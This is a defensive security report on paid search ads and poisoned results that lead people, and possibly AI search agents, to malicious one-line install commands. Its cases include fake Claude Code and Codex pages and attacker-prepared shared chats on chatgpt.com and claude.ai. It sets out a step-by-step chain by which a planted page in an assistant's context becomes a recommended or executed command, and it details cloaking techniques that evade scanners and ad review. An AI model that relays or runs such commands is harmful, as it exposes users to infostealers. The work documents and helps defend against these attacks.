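# Paid placement as a route for steering AI assistants toward harmful sources

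## How a paid or promoted page can become an assistant's advice

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer many questions by searching the web, reading some of the results and then telling the user what to buy, which program to install or which command to type. Some assistants can also run the command themselves. Advertisers can buy places in search results, and others gain them by manipulating rankings, so an attacker may be able to influence this advice by either method. How often that works, and in which products, has to be measured, and there is a great deal of evidence on advertisements that mislead people but much less on advertisements that mislead assistants.

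Malvertising, the use of paid ads to lead people to malware or fraud, is older than most AI assistants. In April 2023 the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, warned that criminals were running fake ads for AI tools and other software on search engines and social media, and that the ads led to cloned sites carrying malware. It advised people to scroll past anything labeled "Ad" or "Sponsored", which works only if they can see the label.

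### Search pages and search agents

A search page mixes sponsored results, which appear because an advertiser paid for the position, with organic results, which the search engine ranks without payment. Google groups its text ads under a single "Sponsored results" heading, with at most four ads per group and a button that collapses the group. The heading can appear at the top or bottom of the page, and above or below the AI Overview, a machine-written summary that Google shows with its results. Organic results can also be harmful, because attackers can manipulate the rankings so that a harmful page appears high for a chosen query, a technique called SEO poisoning. Through either kind of result, a visitor may well land on a lookalike site, built to pass for a real vendor's download or documentation page.

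According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the product typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries when it works with outside search providers. It reviews the first results and may then send narrower queries. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8, and ChatGPT might search first for the general topic and then for one named compound. Because the model writes the queries, an attacker bidding on a search phrase has to guess the model's wording rather than the user's. The results of the first search can also influence what the model searches for next.

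Anthropic describes much the same loop for Claude. The model decides when to search, and Anthropic's service runs the searches and returns the results. These steps may repeat before the model gives an answer that cites sources. A language model that works this way is called a search agent. Retrieval means fetching outside text and giving it to the model, and the model's context is all the text it has available when it answers. In newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, the model can write code to filter the results before they enter its context.

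A person looking at Google's page can use the heading, layout and position on the screen to tell which results are ads. A model that works from retrieved text receives a "sponsored" label only if the search provider passes it on and the software in between keeps it. The retrieved text may not include the ads at all. Citations help only partly, because a link identifies the source of a claim without showing that it is reliable. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and tells users to open the source and check.

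### Why install commands are the dangerous case

A command pasted into a terminal, the text window where a user types instructions to a computer, starts running when the user presses Enter, which leaves less time for second thoughts than most bad advice does. It runs with the user's permissions, so it can read or delete anything the user can, and it can download other programs. Assistants also have an ordinary reason to recommend commands, because they work in text and one line is easier to give than directions through menus that change with every new version. Many legitimate developer tools are installed by pasting a single line, so a request to paste one does not look odd.

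ClickFix is a criminal technique that persuades people to paste a harmful command into their own computer and run it. Microsoft says a page typically presents a small problem, such as a human-verification check or an error message. When the visitor clicks a button, the page copies a command to the clipboard and gives instructions for opening the Windows Run box or a terminal, pasting the command, and pressing Enter. Microsoft first saw the technique in emails between March and June 2024. Malicious ads and hacked websites also lead victims to these pages. In April 2025, one advertising scheme on pirate film sites was sending tens of thousands of visitors a day, perhaps hundreds of thousands, to scam pages that included a ClickFix lure.

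The usual payload is an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, session cookies, keys and wallet files and sends them to the attacker. Lumma Stealer appears to be the most common one in ClickFix campaigns, according to Microsoft. On Macs, Microsoft (2026) traced an attack chain that ended in Atomic Stealer, which takes credentials, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and other sensitive files.

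The technique has become common. In *Current ClickFix Threat Landscape Developments*, RH-ISAC, a security group for retailers and hotels, cites Microsoft's figure that ClickFix accounted for 47% of the 2025 cases in which its Defender Experts team saw how intruders first got in. ESET (2026), a security company, found that its ClickFix detections rose by 108% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, though they stayed below the peak of early 2025. This figure counts fake verification pages however visitors reached them, so it doesn't measure how much of the traffic advertisers paid for.

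### What the operating system checks, and when

Pasted commands appeal to attackers partly because they bypass checks that Apple and Microsoft built for downloaded files. When someone downloads a file on Windows, the system records where it came from in a tag called the Mark of the Web, and may warn the user or block the file when they open it. Pasted text has no exact equivalent. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024), by a Microsoft employee who works on its Defender security products, points out that Chrome-type browsers do store the source address alongside copied text, so a receiving program could look it up and warn the user, but only if it is written to do so.

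A second gap occurs when the command fetches a file. Windows programs can start other programs through different system functions, and Microsoft put its security prompts in only one of them. text/plain's *SmartScreen Application Reputation, with Pictures* (2023) explains that a double-click uses the function ShellExecute, which triggers a reputation check on a marked file. The command prompt and PowerShell use CreateProcess, which doesn't trigger a check, so even a marked file can start without a warning. Separate antivirus software still scans files and watches behaviour.

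On a Mac, a component called Gatekeeper checks software from outside the App Store. According to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, it verifies that the program comes from an identified developer, that Apple has scanned it for known malware (a step called notarization) and that nobody has altered it since. It also asks for the user's approval before the program first opens. Wardle (2026), in *ClickFix*, writes that these protections regulate applications, not commands that a user enters in an open terminal session. Files downloaded with a command-line tool also tend to lack the quarantine tag that a browser attaches, as The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* notes of curl. Apple says that macOS still checks all software for known malicious content at first opening by default, however it arrived. The attacker therefore avoids the identity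 check and the approval prompt but not the malware scan, though malware that nobody has catalogued yet may pass that too.

Apple's own security changes may have pushed attackers toward ClickFix. 9to5Mac links the decline of fake installers to a recent macOS version that made unsigned software harder to open, and calls ClickFix the cheap replacement because it needs no signing certificate. Apple responded by adding a warning on pasted commands in macOS 26.4, which MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) dates to March 2026. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* lists a "chat agent" among the places people copy such commands from.

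According to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*, the warning appears only if the user has not opened Terminal for more than 30 days, the Mac has no common developer tools on it, and the text comes from a browser, a mail or messaging program, or a similar app. Someone installing a coding agent will often have used Terminal recently or have developer tools installed, and so won't see the warning. A further protection covers every terminal program. It monitors what a pasted command does and blocks it if it contacts a known malicious address or behaves like known malware. Apple describes both protections as responses to a user's paste, so it isn't clear that either would apply when an agent runs a command through its own access to the shell.

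### The chain, step by step

Suppose Quillpack, an invented name, is a free command-line program that converts documents, and its real website gives a one-line install command. An attack on people who want it has five steps.

1. The attacker obtains a placement. They register a web address close to Quillpack's, copy its documentation, put their own command where the real one stood, and either buy an ad for searches about installing Quillpack or push the copy up the organic ranking.
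2. Somebody clicks the result, or a search agent retrieves the page and its text enters the model's context.
3. The page passes for genuine. A person recognises the logo. A model has text that names the right product and answers exactly the question the user asked.
4. The command becomes a recommendation. On the lookalike site the page itself supplies it. An assistant repeats it in an answer, perhaps with a citation that leads back to the lookalike site.
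5. The command runs, because the person pastes it or because the agent has permission to use the terminal. An infostealer goes to work, possibly alongside a working copy of Quillpack so that nothing seems wrong.

Any of these steps can fail. The ad platform may reject the ad, the search provider may leave ads out of what it sends to the assistant, the model may notice the odd address, or the agent may have to ask before it runs anything. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Many experiments put a harmful page straight into the model's context and report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the assistant did what the attacker wanted. These tests cover the third and fourth steps, and sometimes the fifth. Suppose a model passed on the planted command in half of all tests, but the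 page reached the context for only one query in a thousand. The assistant would then pass on the command for one query in two thousand. The attack success rate alone can therefore badly overstate the danger, or understate it where the attacker can choose which queries to target.

The second step is complicated by cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to reviewers and scanners and a harmful one to intended victims. In the Mac campaign that Microsoft described in August 2026, which used more than 250 web addresses, the pages at first carried the harmful command openly in their source code. The operators later added a screening script that collected details of each visitor's browser, graphics hardware and time zone, which the server used to decide what to send. Simple crawlers got an empty page, and analysis systems that failed the test got a decoy, such as a page for a VPN extension.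 Visitors who appeared to be on a genuine Mac got the lure, which included a forged "Verified Publisher" badge. Microsoft did not test assistants, but an assistant whose fetching software looks like a crawler would presumably receive the decoy too. It could then recommend the link without detecting that the user would see a different page.

The risk also depends on whether a person or the software carries out the last step. ESET observes that a person usually remains responsible for the final action with a chatbot, whereas an agent may execute scripts or make payments itself. ESET examined a selection of agent skills, add-on packages that give an AI agent instructions or code for a new task, and found that 84% of them executed commands that the user had not started. ESET had picked these skills for deeper analysis, so the share among all skills may be lower. Even so, a good deal of software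 already in use gives people no chance to question a strange line of text before an agent acts on it.

### Two questions, four cases

Reports of attacks involving AI tend to conflate whether anyone paid for the placement with whether a person or an assistant picked the harmful source. Separating the two gives four cases.

| | A person chose the harmful source | An assistant chose the harmful source |
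|---|---|---|
| Paid placement | Someone clicks a sponsored result and follows the page's instructions | A sponsored result or other ad enters the context, and the assistant recommends or runs what it offers |
| Unpaid placement | Someone clicks a poisoned organic result or visits a hacked site | A promoted or spam page enters the context through ordinary search, and the assistant recommends or runs what it offers |

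The search ads for fake copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, belong at the top left. The case where Bing's AI search pointed users to a fake installer for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, belongs at the bottom right.

Some cases involve a chatbot but do not belong in the right-hand column, because a person clicked an ad and no assistant searched for or compared sources. The Eclectic Light Company's author searched Google for a way to free disk space on a Mac, clicked the top sponsored result and arrived at a conversation on ChatGPT's real website. Attackers had prepared the conversation, and its command installed Atomic Stealer on the author's test machine. ChatGPT's name and web address made the page seem trustworthy. Wardle introduces a similar sponsored Google result, seen by more than 15,000 people, as language models "naively propagating" the attack, but the route he describes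 also starts with a person clicking a paid link.

In June 2025, Microsoft found fraudulent emails with a button that linked through a Google Ads redirect address to hide its destination. The attack used advertising infrastructure, but it reached victims by email, and the attackers had not bought a place in search results.

People's well-documented tendency to click malicious ads (top left of the table) does not show that assistants act on paid items (top right). Assistants may not receive ads at all, and a model that does receive one may be more or less easily misled by it than a hurried person. ESET forecasts that the instructions in fake AI help pages, which usually target humans, could easily be repackaged for agents. To establish a top-right case, an investigator would need a record of the assistant retrieving the paid item and an answer or action that drew on it.

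## How attackers buy search ads that lead to harmful install commands

In the best-documented attacks, someone bought an ad and a person clicked it. During 2026, several security companies traced ads aimed at people who wanted to install AI coding tools, from the bid to the harmful install command. No AI assistant searched or chose a source in any of these cases.

### Bidding for a search

Google auctions the places above its organic results separately for each search. Advertisers choose the search phrases, or keywords, that should trigger their ads, and set the most they will pay for a click. When someone types a matching query, Google automatically ranks the competing ads by bid and by quality, an estimate of how likely people are to click and how well the ad and its landing page fit the query. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and pays roughly the minimum needed to keep its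 position.

Google doesn't publish the exact formula, but a simplified version multiplies the bid by the quality score. Suppose the real maker of Quillpack, the invented document converter, bids $1 with a quality score of 8, and an attacker bids $3 with a score of 4. The attacker wins, 12 to 8, and pays about $2 a click, the bid that would match the maker's 8. The attacker's quality score may not be low, because a faithful copy of Quillpack's documentation probably fits the query well. If the maker of a free program buys no ads, the attacker only has to meet Google's minimum. At $2 a click, if one visitor in fifty runs the command, each infected computer costs the attacker $100, unless the attacker can make somebody else pay for the ads.

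Green (2026) writes in *Google Search malvertising campaign continues, now impersonating Ahrefs* that Google advertisers can target searches by location, device type and matches to particular email domains. An attacker who knows where a company's staff work can direct the ad at them. Narrow targeting presumably also keeps most researchers from seeing the ad and reporting it.

Once the ad runs, it appears above the genuine site, no matter how well that site ranks. Many people will not notice that it is an ad. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of advertising that imitates news articles, cites earlier research in which users often struggled to tell Google's search ads from organic results because the labels were unclear, and clicked ads unintentionally.

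### Whose account runs the ad

An attacker needs an advertiser account to bid. They can try to open a new one, but Google asks advertisers to prove who they are with legal documents that show a name and location, according to 404 Media's *A Top Google Search Result for Claude Plugins Was Planted by Hackers*. In Australia, 98% of the ads seen in 2025 came from advertisers whose identity Google had verified, according to the company's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*.

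Verification ties an account to a legal name, but it doesn't establish who will use the account later or what the advertised page will contain by then. An established company's account is therefore worth stealing, because it comes with completed checks, a record of ordinary ads and a budget the company pays for.

Attackers also use ads to steal these accounts. Green, who works for the browser-security company Push Security, describes a January 2026 campaign against people who searched Google for Ahrefs, a marketing tool. A sponsored result led to a copy of the Ahrefs site, where every link opened a fake Google sign-in page. When a victim entered a password and completed the second login check, the attackers captured the logged-in session and could take over the Google account. Green thinks they chose Ahrefs because employees who use it very likely have access to Google Ads as well. Push Security's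 *Analysing a malvertising attack targeting business Google accounts intercepted by Push* describes an attack whose victim had searched for "Google ads" in order to log in.

Advertising agencies use manager accounts to run campaigns for their clients, and Green points out that a thief who takes over a manager account gains control of every client account linked to it. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that criminals have since used the names of the three assistants to collect advertisers' passwords and login codes.

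### From the ad's address to the landing page

The address shown in a search ad doesn't always reveal who runs the page it leads to. Google requires the displayed domain to match the landing page's domain, but *InstallFix*, Push Security's report on fake install pages (updated March 2026), notes that search engines typically leave out the subdomain, the part in front of the registered name. Anyone can get a subdomain from a website-building service such as Squarespace, so a fake page there may appear under the name of a well-known, honest company. Push found fake pages on Squarespace, Cloudflare Pages and Tencent EdgeOne. These services are also hard to block, because a filter that blocked all of Squarespace would cut off many legitimate sites.

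A search ad may send the browser through redirects before it reaches the final page. In a redirect, a server tells the browser to load a different address. Advertisers routinely use redirects to count clicks. Attackers can use each one to inspect the visitor before deciding where to send them. They can also use redirects to change the destination after Google has approved the ad, without editing the ad.

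The landing page copies the real vendor's page. Push describes near pixel-perfect replicas of the Claude Code installation page, with the same branding and documentation sidebar, where the only meaningful change was the server that the install command contacted. On some of them, clicking anything else sent the visitor to Anthropic's real site, so someone who had run the command could carry on reading genuine documentation with no reason for suspicion.

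### What ad review can miss

Google reviews ads before they run, and much of that review is now automatic. According to the online advertising trade publication PPC Land, by the end of 2025 Google instantly reviewed most new responsive search ads and blocked harmful ones at submission. In this format, the advertiser supplies several headlines and descriptions for Google to combine. An instant check can catch a banned phrase or a known bad address, but it's much less useful against a page that looks harmless whenever Google visits.

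Criminals can get cloaking as a service. *1Campaign* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform built to get malicious Google ads through review and keep them running. Its developer has maintained it for more than three years and offers support through Telegram channels. The software gives each visitor a fraud score from 0 to 100 and blocks IP addresses that belong to cloud providers, security companies, Microsoft and Google. In one cryptocurrency campaign that Kelley examined, it let through 10 of 1,676 visitors, or 0.6%.

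The 99.4% of visitors blocked may include ordinary users outside the target group, because the operator could also exclude whole countries and types of device. The figure also comes from a single campaign. It therefore doesn't quite show how well such tools exclude security scanners, though Kelley takes it as a sign of this. Still, the tool would block an ad reviewer who connects from a Google address, which is enough for the attacker.

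Microsoft explains in more technical detail how such a gate works, in its August 2026 report on the Mac campaign with the screening script. The script checks the graphics hardware because a virtual machine often doesn't look like a real Mac. It also tests for automation in two ways:

- The script writes a specially made function to the browser's developer console. In an ordinary browser nothing happens, but a tool that records console output converts the function to text, and a counter inside the function goes up.
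- The script checks whether the browser can play MP4 video. A genuine browser handles this in its built-in code, while some disguised automated browsers fake the answer in JavaScript, and the script can detect the difference.

The server decides afresh for each request, so the same address can be harmless at one moment and dangerous at the next.

An automated scanner's clean result therefore covers only the response it received. To get the lure, a scanner would have to resemble a real Mac in every respect that the gate tests, including the graphics hardware. A simple scanner that runs no scripts still receives the gate's own code and can learn to recognise it. Microsoft says the gate is often easier to detect reliably than the malware behind it, but warns that legitimate anti-bot services use similar checks, so defenders need to combine several signs. Microsoft doesn't say how visitors reached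 these pages, so the campaign is evidence about cloaking but doesn't show that ads were involved.

Google can also remove an ad and leave the rest of the operation running. Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported* covers a study in which researchers at New York University and Radboud University searched Google's public ad archive for deceptive software ads and reported a sample of them. Google took some down but left others up even though it acknowledged that they broke its rules. After Google removed one reported ad that led to a domain linked to a known malware campaign, 41 other ads pointing to the same domain kept running.

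Blocking the domain would have stopped all 42, but only for a while. One of the researchers told Help Net Security that the operators often move to new addresses. Shared infrastructure can still expose them when they do. In late 2024, Silent Push's *Google Advertising Out to Lunch?* linked at least ten malware campaigns, which ran in Google Ads over about a month, to two server addresses. The company said any junior analyst could do the lookup.

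### The fake Claude Code pages

Push Security coined the name InstallFix for a form of ClickFix in which attackers don't need to invent a problem for the victim to fix, because someone who searches for installation instructions has already decided to run a command. Push sums up the security of one-line installs as "trust the domain."

Push found that visitors reached the fake Claude Code pages exclusively through sponsored Google results, for searches such as "Claude Code install" and "Claude Code CLI". The malware matched Amatera, an infostealer that its makers sell to other criminals by subscription. Push first took identical files on different sites as a sign of one attacker, then added that other researchers had found a variety of similar payloads. By 16 March, Push had also found pages that imitated NotebookLM, Google's research and note-taking tool.

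Bitdefender's *Windows and macOS Malware Spreads via Fake “Claude Code” Google Ads* describes the same campaign, which IT Brief New Zealand's *Fake Claude AI ads spread malware to target developers* (2026) covered on 12 March. The fake page detected the visitor's operating system and offered a matching command. Windows users got an infostealer, while Mac users got a backdoor, which lets an attacker run further commands remotely.

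Bitdefender traced the ad to the account of a real Malaysian company and believes that attackers had broken into it. Google has since deactivated the account. Bitdefender also suggests that the "Sponsored" label helped the attackers, because people assume that Google has vetted the ads it sells. It advises people to avoid sponsored results when downloading software.

404 Media learned of its case from a reader, Dan Foley. He had Claude Code and wanted to connect one of its plugins to his GitHub account, so he searched Google for "github plugin claude code". The top result was a sponsored link to a Squarespace page that imitated Anthropic's documentation. Foley ran the search and clicked the ad himself, rather than having Claude do it. He noticed that the page's install command for Macs used an encoding to hide its download address. He decoded the address and found that the command fetched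 software from an unrelated site, which a public malware-tracking service had recently linked to an infostealer.

Google's ad center listed the advertiser as "Enhancv R&D", a verified advertiser in Bulgaria. 404 Media did not establish who controlled the account, so the name doesn't show that the company was involved in the ad. After Foley, a user, reported the ad, Google removed it and suspended the account. A spokesperson said that Google combines Gemini-powered tools with human review, and Google says it catches the vast majority of such ads before they run.

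The page Foley found closely resembles the ones that Push and Bitdefender described and may well belong to the same operation, so the three reports shouldn't be counted as independent campaigns. If it does, the attackers had at least two advertiser accounts in different countries, and suspending one would not have stopped them. Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, in *Warning for Mac users*, also describes a fake Claude Code page that people reached through Google Ads, but with a different infostealer, MacSync. Several groups may have copied one idea, or one group may have changed its malware.

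Verification did provide a clue in Foley's case, because the named advertiser was a company other than Anthropic, which makes Claude Code. Anyone who opens the advertiser's details can see the mismatch, though few people will do so before clicking. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, since agencies and resellers can have legitimate reasons to advertise other companies' products.

### Codex, Homebrew and a detour through Bing

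By August attackers were doing the same with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *When Trust Becomes the Payload in a Fake Codex ClickFix Campaign*, Osmani and Waizel (2026) followed sponsored results to convincing pages on Google Sites, Google's free website builder. The ad appeared above OpenAI's own listing for searches such as "codex macos download", according to SiliconANGLE's *Fake Codex installer tricks Mac users into pasting malware, Cato finds* (2026). Visitors went from a Google ad to a page on a Google service, and the page itself contained no malicious code for a scanner to find.

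This campaign's cloaking was cruder than the gate Microsoft analysed. Help Net Security's *Fake OpenAI Codex download tricks macOS users into installing malware* explains that one set of pages kept the lure at a slightly misspelled path. Visitors who used the correct spelling, or any device other than a Mac, saw a harmless product page. An analyst who corrected the spelling or checked the link on a Windows computer would have found nothing wrong.

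In October Push reported a campaign it called Adception. 三村 (2026), in *Google広告からBingの正規URLを経由し偽Claudeサイトへ誘導*, explains that the Google ad linked to a genuine address at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Search engines use click-tracking addresses to record a click and then forward the browser to the advertiser's page, which in this case was a fake Claude installation page. A reviewer or filter that judged the ad by its address would have seen a reputable Microsoft domain. Two layers of cloaking then hid the fake page from unwanted visitors.

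The Adception page also substituted a malicious command when the visitor copied the one on the screen. On the March pages, a careful visitor who read the address inside the command might have noticed that it wasn't Anthropic's. On the October page, the visitor would have had to read the command again after pasting it. CNN Indonesia's *Waspada Iklan Claude Palsu di Google, Pengguna Mac Jadi Sasaran* (2026) warned that the campaign was aimed at Mac users, and *Fake Claude Code Installers Spread Through Google Ads* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) emphasised the danger to company computers.

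The most recent report, from November, has the strongest hints of hijacked accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) summarises findings by Cato Networks, the security company that also published the Codex research. Ads for Claude Code, Codex and Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac developer tools, ran under the names of real businesses unrelated to software, including a nutrition company. A fake Codex ad still contained some text about health products, apparently left over from the business whose account ran it.

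Cato can't prove that anyone took over these accounts, although the leftover text is hard to explain otherwise. It also doesn't attribute all the attacks to one group. Some of the Claude and Codex pages used the same servers later in the attack chain, which Cato considers good evidence of a link, but it treats the Homebrew pages and one other chain as separate.

### How common these ads are

In January 2026, Green wrote that Google Search had delivered four in five of the ClickFix attacks that Push Security intercepted. In its March report, the company said that people reached four in five lures from search engines. Neither version separates sponsored from organic results. Since SEO poisoning can also lead people from a search page to a ClickFix lure, the share that came from paid ads could be well below 80%. Push also doesn't say how many attacks it counted.

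The figure also depends on whose browsers Push monitors. Push sells companies a browser tool that intercepts attacks on their employees. These companies usually filter their email, which removes many malicious messages before anyone can click a link, so a disproportionate share of the lures that still reach a browser will come from search. Home users may show a different mix. Push also has a commercial reason to emphasise search, because it markets its product as protection against attacks that bypass email filters. The figure is still good evidence that search is a major route to ClickFix pages inside companies, but it is weak evidence about the share that comes from ads or about people outside companies.

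Google's totals are far larger, but they don't include a separate count of ads that led to malware. Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and suspended more than 24.9 million advertiser accounts, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. About 602 million of the ads broke the rules most closely associated with scams, and Google suspended 4 million accounts for scam-related activity. The report lists 2 million pages under "Malware or Unwanted Software", but those are pages on websites that carry Google's ads, not pages that advertisers paid to promote.

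Google also says that it stopped over 99% of the 8.3 billion ads before anyone saw them. The remainder could still be as many as 83 million ads that Google caught only after they had started to run. The percentage also leaves out malicious ads that Google never caught, so it can't show what share of all malicious ads gets through.

The yearly changes are also hard to interpret. PPC Land reports that Google suspended 12.7 million accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025. The latest fall could mean that fewer criminals tried, that Google caught fewer of them, or that it suspended fewer honest advertisers by mistake. Google favours the last explanation and says that incorrect suspensions fell by 80%. But it doesn't say how many there were before the fall, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 14.3 million drop this explains.

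The study of Google's ad archive comes closer to measuring what gets past review, because it started from ads that Google had accepted. Help Net Security reports that among 188,000 software-related ads, the researchers' system identified 238 that used false virus warnings or similar scares, 3,346 that made false claims and 258 that hid who was behind them. These make up about 2% of the total if no ad falls into two groups, and they were shown well over 100 million times in Europe alone. Language models made the final judgements, so some will be wrong. The 2% is also a poor guide to how often someone who looks up a coding tool meets a malicious command, because most of these ads were deceptive in other ways than ads for fake install pages, which may be false only about who the advertiser is.

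The number of people who ran one of these commands is unknown, and Push and Bitdefender give no count of victims. The attackers may know roughly how many did, because the malware loader in the Claude chain that Cato studied sent a message to their server to record that someone had pasted the command.

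## Ads that lead to malicious pages on AI companies' own websites

A careful visitor could spot the fake install pages for Claude Code and Codex because their addresses didn't belong to Anthropic or OpenAI. Since late 2025, attackers have also bought ads that lead to chatgpt.com and claude.ai, the companies' real websites, where users can publish their own pages. These ads correctly show the vendor's domain, but an attacker wrote the text on the page.

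### How a user's page gets a trusted address

ChatGPT and Claude let users share a conversation through a public link. Anyone with the link can view the conversation, according to the summary of OpenAI's documentation in eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs*. Claude users can also publish artifacts, which are small web pages or programs that Claude generates alongside a chat. ChatGPT has custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that follow instructions written by their creator. Shared chats, artifacts and custom GPTs all have addresses on the AI company's own domain.

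Ads for these pages comply with Google's rule on matching domains, which evidently doesn't require the advertiser to own the domain.

An attacker who wanted to infect Quillpack's users could ask a chatbot to write an installation guide around a command the attacker supplies, then remove the earlier messages and share the rest. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes a similar real case, in which attackers used crafted prompts to get the guide from ChatGPT and then cleaned up the preceding dialogue. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) notes that attackers can promote the link to the shared chat with a paid ad or through SEO poisoning. Cyber Security News reports that attackers on Claude also set their display name to "Apple Support" so that the shared chat seemed to come from Apple.

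### The ChatGPT and Grok conversations of December 2025

In November 2025, Sophos, a security company, saw a sponsored result for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, that led to a fake page on Google Sites. By December, attackers were using the same lure on ChatGPT's own website. Kaspersky (2025) found that they had bought ads for searches such as "chatgpt atlas". The ads led to a shared ChatGPT conversation laid out as an installation guide for Macs. The command in the guide fetched a script that kept prompting for the system password until the user entered the correct one, then installed Atomic Stealer (AMOS) and a backdoor.

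The best-known infection began when a Mac user searched Google for ways to clear disk space. *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, by the security company Huntress, traces an alert of December 5 to that search. Near the top of the results were two shared conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation and ran the command it gave. Huntress got the same kind of results when it reworded the search, for example as "free up storage on Mac".

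Accounts differ on whether anyone paid for these two results. Huntress attributes them to SEO poisoning, but also writes that both appeared above the organic results, where Google puts ads. Jonathan Semon, who co-wrote the Huntress report, described the ChatGPT link as a sponsored result in IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025), and Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* also says the victim clicked a sponsored link. Google told IT Brew that it had suspended the accounts linked to the campaigns because they violated its ads policies. The ChatGPT link was therefore very probably an ad, but the evidence about the Grok link is weaker.

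Nagar, Waugh and Ragazzi of the consultancy Kroll investigated another infection with Atomic Stealer. The victim's browser history led them to a ChatGPT conversation presented as a fix for a Mac's sound, and they found a Google ad that put the conversation at the top of the search results.

Semon sent his findings to Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI did not answer IT Brew's questions, and xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies." According to Engadget, the ChatGPT link stayed on Google for at least half a day after Huntress published its warning, then disappeared. Semon proposed that AI companies put a notice on every shared conversation advising readers not to run commands or download anything from it.

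### Claude artifacts and shared chats in 2026

In February 2026, attackers used a published Claude artifact to spread MacSync, the infostealer that Azerbaijan's emergency team also found behind a fake Claude Code page. They advertised the artifact through hijacked Google Ads accounts, according to Hackread's *Google Ads and Claude AI Abused to Spread MacSync Malware via ClickFix*. Moonlock Lab, a research group at the Mac software company MacPaw, counted more than 15,600 exposed users across two variants of the campaign, according to Anvilogic's *MacSync Infostealer via ClickFix & Claude Artifact Abuse* (2026). Those users did not necessarily run the command on the page.

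Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* is the most detailed record and covers April 8 to June 14, 2026. During the first four waves, the ads led to lookalike sites on GitLab Pages, a free web-hosting service. The attackers imitated Claude, Codex, Perplexity, the code editor Cursor and JetBrains programming tools, and also ran fake Mac clean-up pages. On May 6 they began sending people to shared chats on claude.ai, and by the sixth wave all the traffic Trend Micro saw went there.

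Trend Micro counts 106 malicious hostnames (the full names of web servers), 92 of them on GitLab Pages. Every shared chat has the same hostname, claude.ai, so this count is of very little use for assessing the later waves. Trend Micro also reports more than 2,000 "victims" in seven weeks, but its dates span almost ten weeks. Its figures for the six waves add up to 2,530, but they count "traffic hits". A hit presumably means that someone's browser loaded the page. Trend Micro doesn't say how many people ran a command, or how it treated repeat visits by one person.

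About a quarter of the hits, 626, were on claude.ai. The attackers spread them over at least 45 shared chats in the fifth wave and at least 61 in the sixth. If no chat appeared in both waves, each got about six visits on average. Removing a single page would therefore have hindered the attackers very little, since they could replace it by having another conversation and clicking "Share".

About two-thirds of the hits came from the Asia-Pacific region and 30.5% from Taiwan alone. Trend Micro thinks this suggests the ads were deliberately targeted. But Trend Micro is a Japanese company, so it may have more customers to observe in the region.

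There is strong evidence that someone paid for this traffic, although researchers could not directly reproduce the sponsored results. The URLs visitors loaded contained the tracking codes Google adds when someone clicks an ad, including the campaign number. Trend Micro found 33 new campaign numbers in the sixth wave.

Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026) credits Berk Albayrak, a security engineer at Trendyol Group, with reporting the ads on May 10, four days after Trend Micro's first recorded hits on claude.ai. Two days later, Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) warned that ads for searches like "Claude Mac download" led to real Claude chats. The ads continued despite these warnings. Cyber Security News reports that Zscaler, another security company, counted 22 Google campaign numbers between June 12 and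 June 19. Zscaler's dates overlap with the end of Trend Micro's record, and both companies saw chats disguised as Apple support, so they may well have watched the same operation.

In July, attackers used a different Claude feature, published artifacts. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes one that imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app. People who searched for the app on Bing reached the artifact on claude.ai, and its download link sent them to an outside website that delivered SectopRAT, a remote-access trojan that lets an attacker control the computer. The campaign hit more than 29 organizations. Huntress calls it malvertising but doesn't state that the Bing result was an ad, so it's less certain than in the shared-chat campaign that the attackers paid for placement.

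### A fake outage and a fake model

The shared chats worked only if the reader pasted a command. Maharaj (2026), in *LLMShare*, describes an attack that did not require this. The attackers used ChatGPT's ability to display code as a finished web page to build a notice claiming that ChatGPT was overloaded and that users should download the desktop app. Ads on searches for "chatgpt", "chatgpt free" and misspellings such as "chatgo" led to this notice at a genuine chatgpt.com address. The notice's button opened a lookalike site that offered a malicious program.

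The attackers used cloaking on the lookalike site, so when researchers at Push Security, where Maharaj works, checked it with the scanning service URLScan, the scanner received a page about an unrelated virtual-reality company. The chatgpt.com page didn't need cloaking because reputation filters already treat the domain as safe.

In September, attackers advertised a custom GPT named "Plus 5.6", which sounds like an official OpenAI model. Whatever a user typed, it gave essentially the same answer, that ChatGPT was having problems and a backup address was available (Keverenge, 2026, *Real ChatGPT pages are being abused to deliver malware*). That address led to a fake Cloudflare security check on Google Sites, with a ClickFix command for Windows. The command installed a remote-access trojan that could view the screen, search files and use the webcam and microphone.

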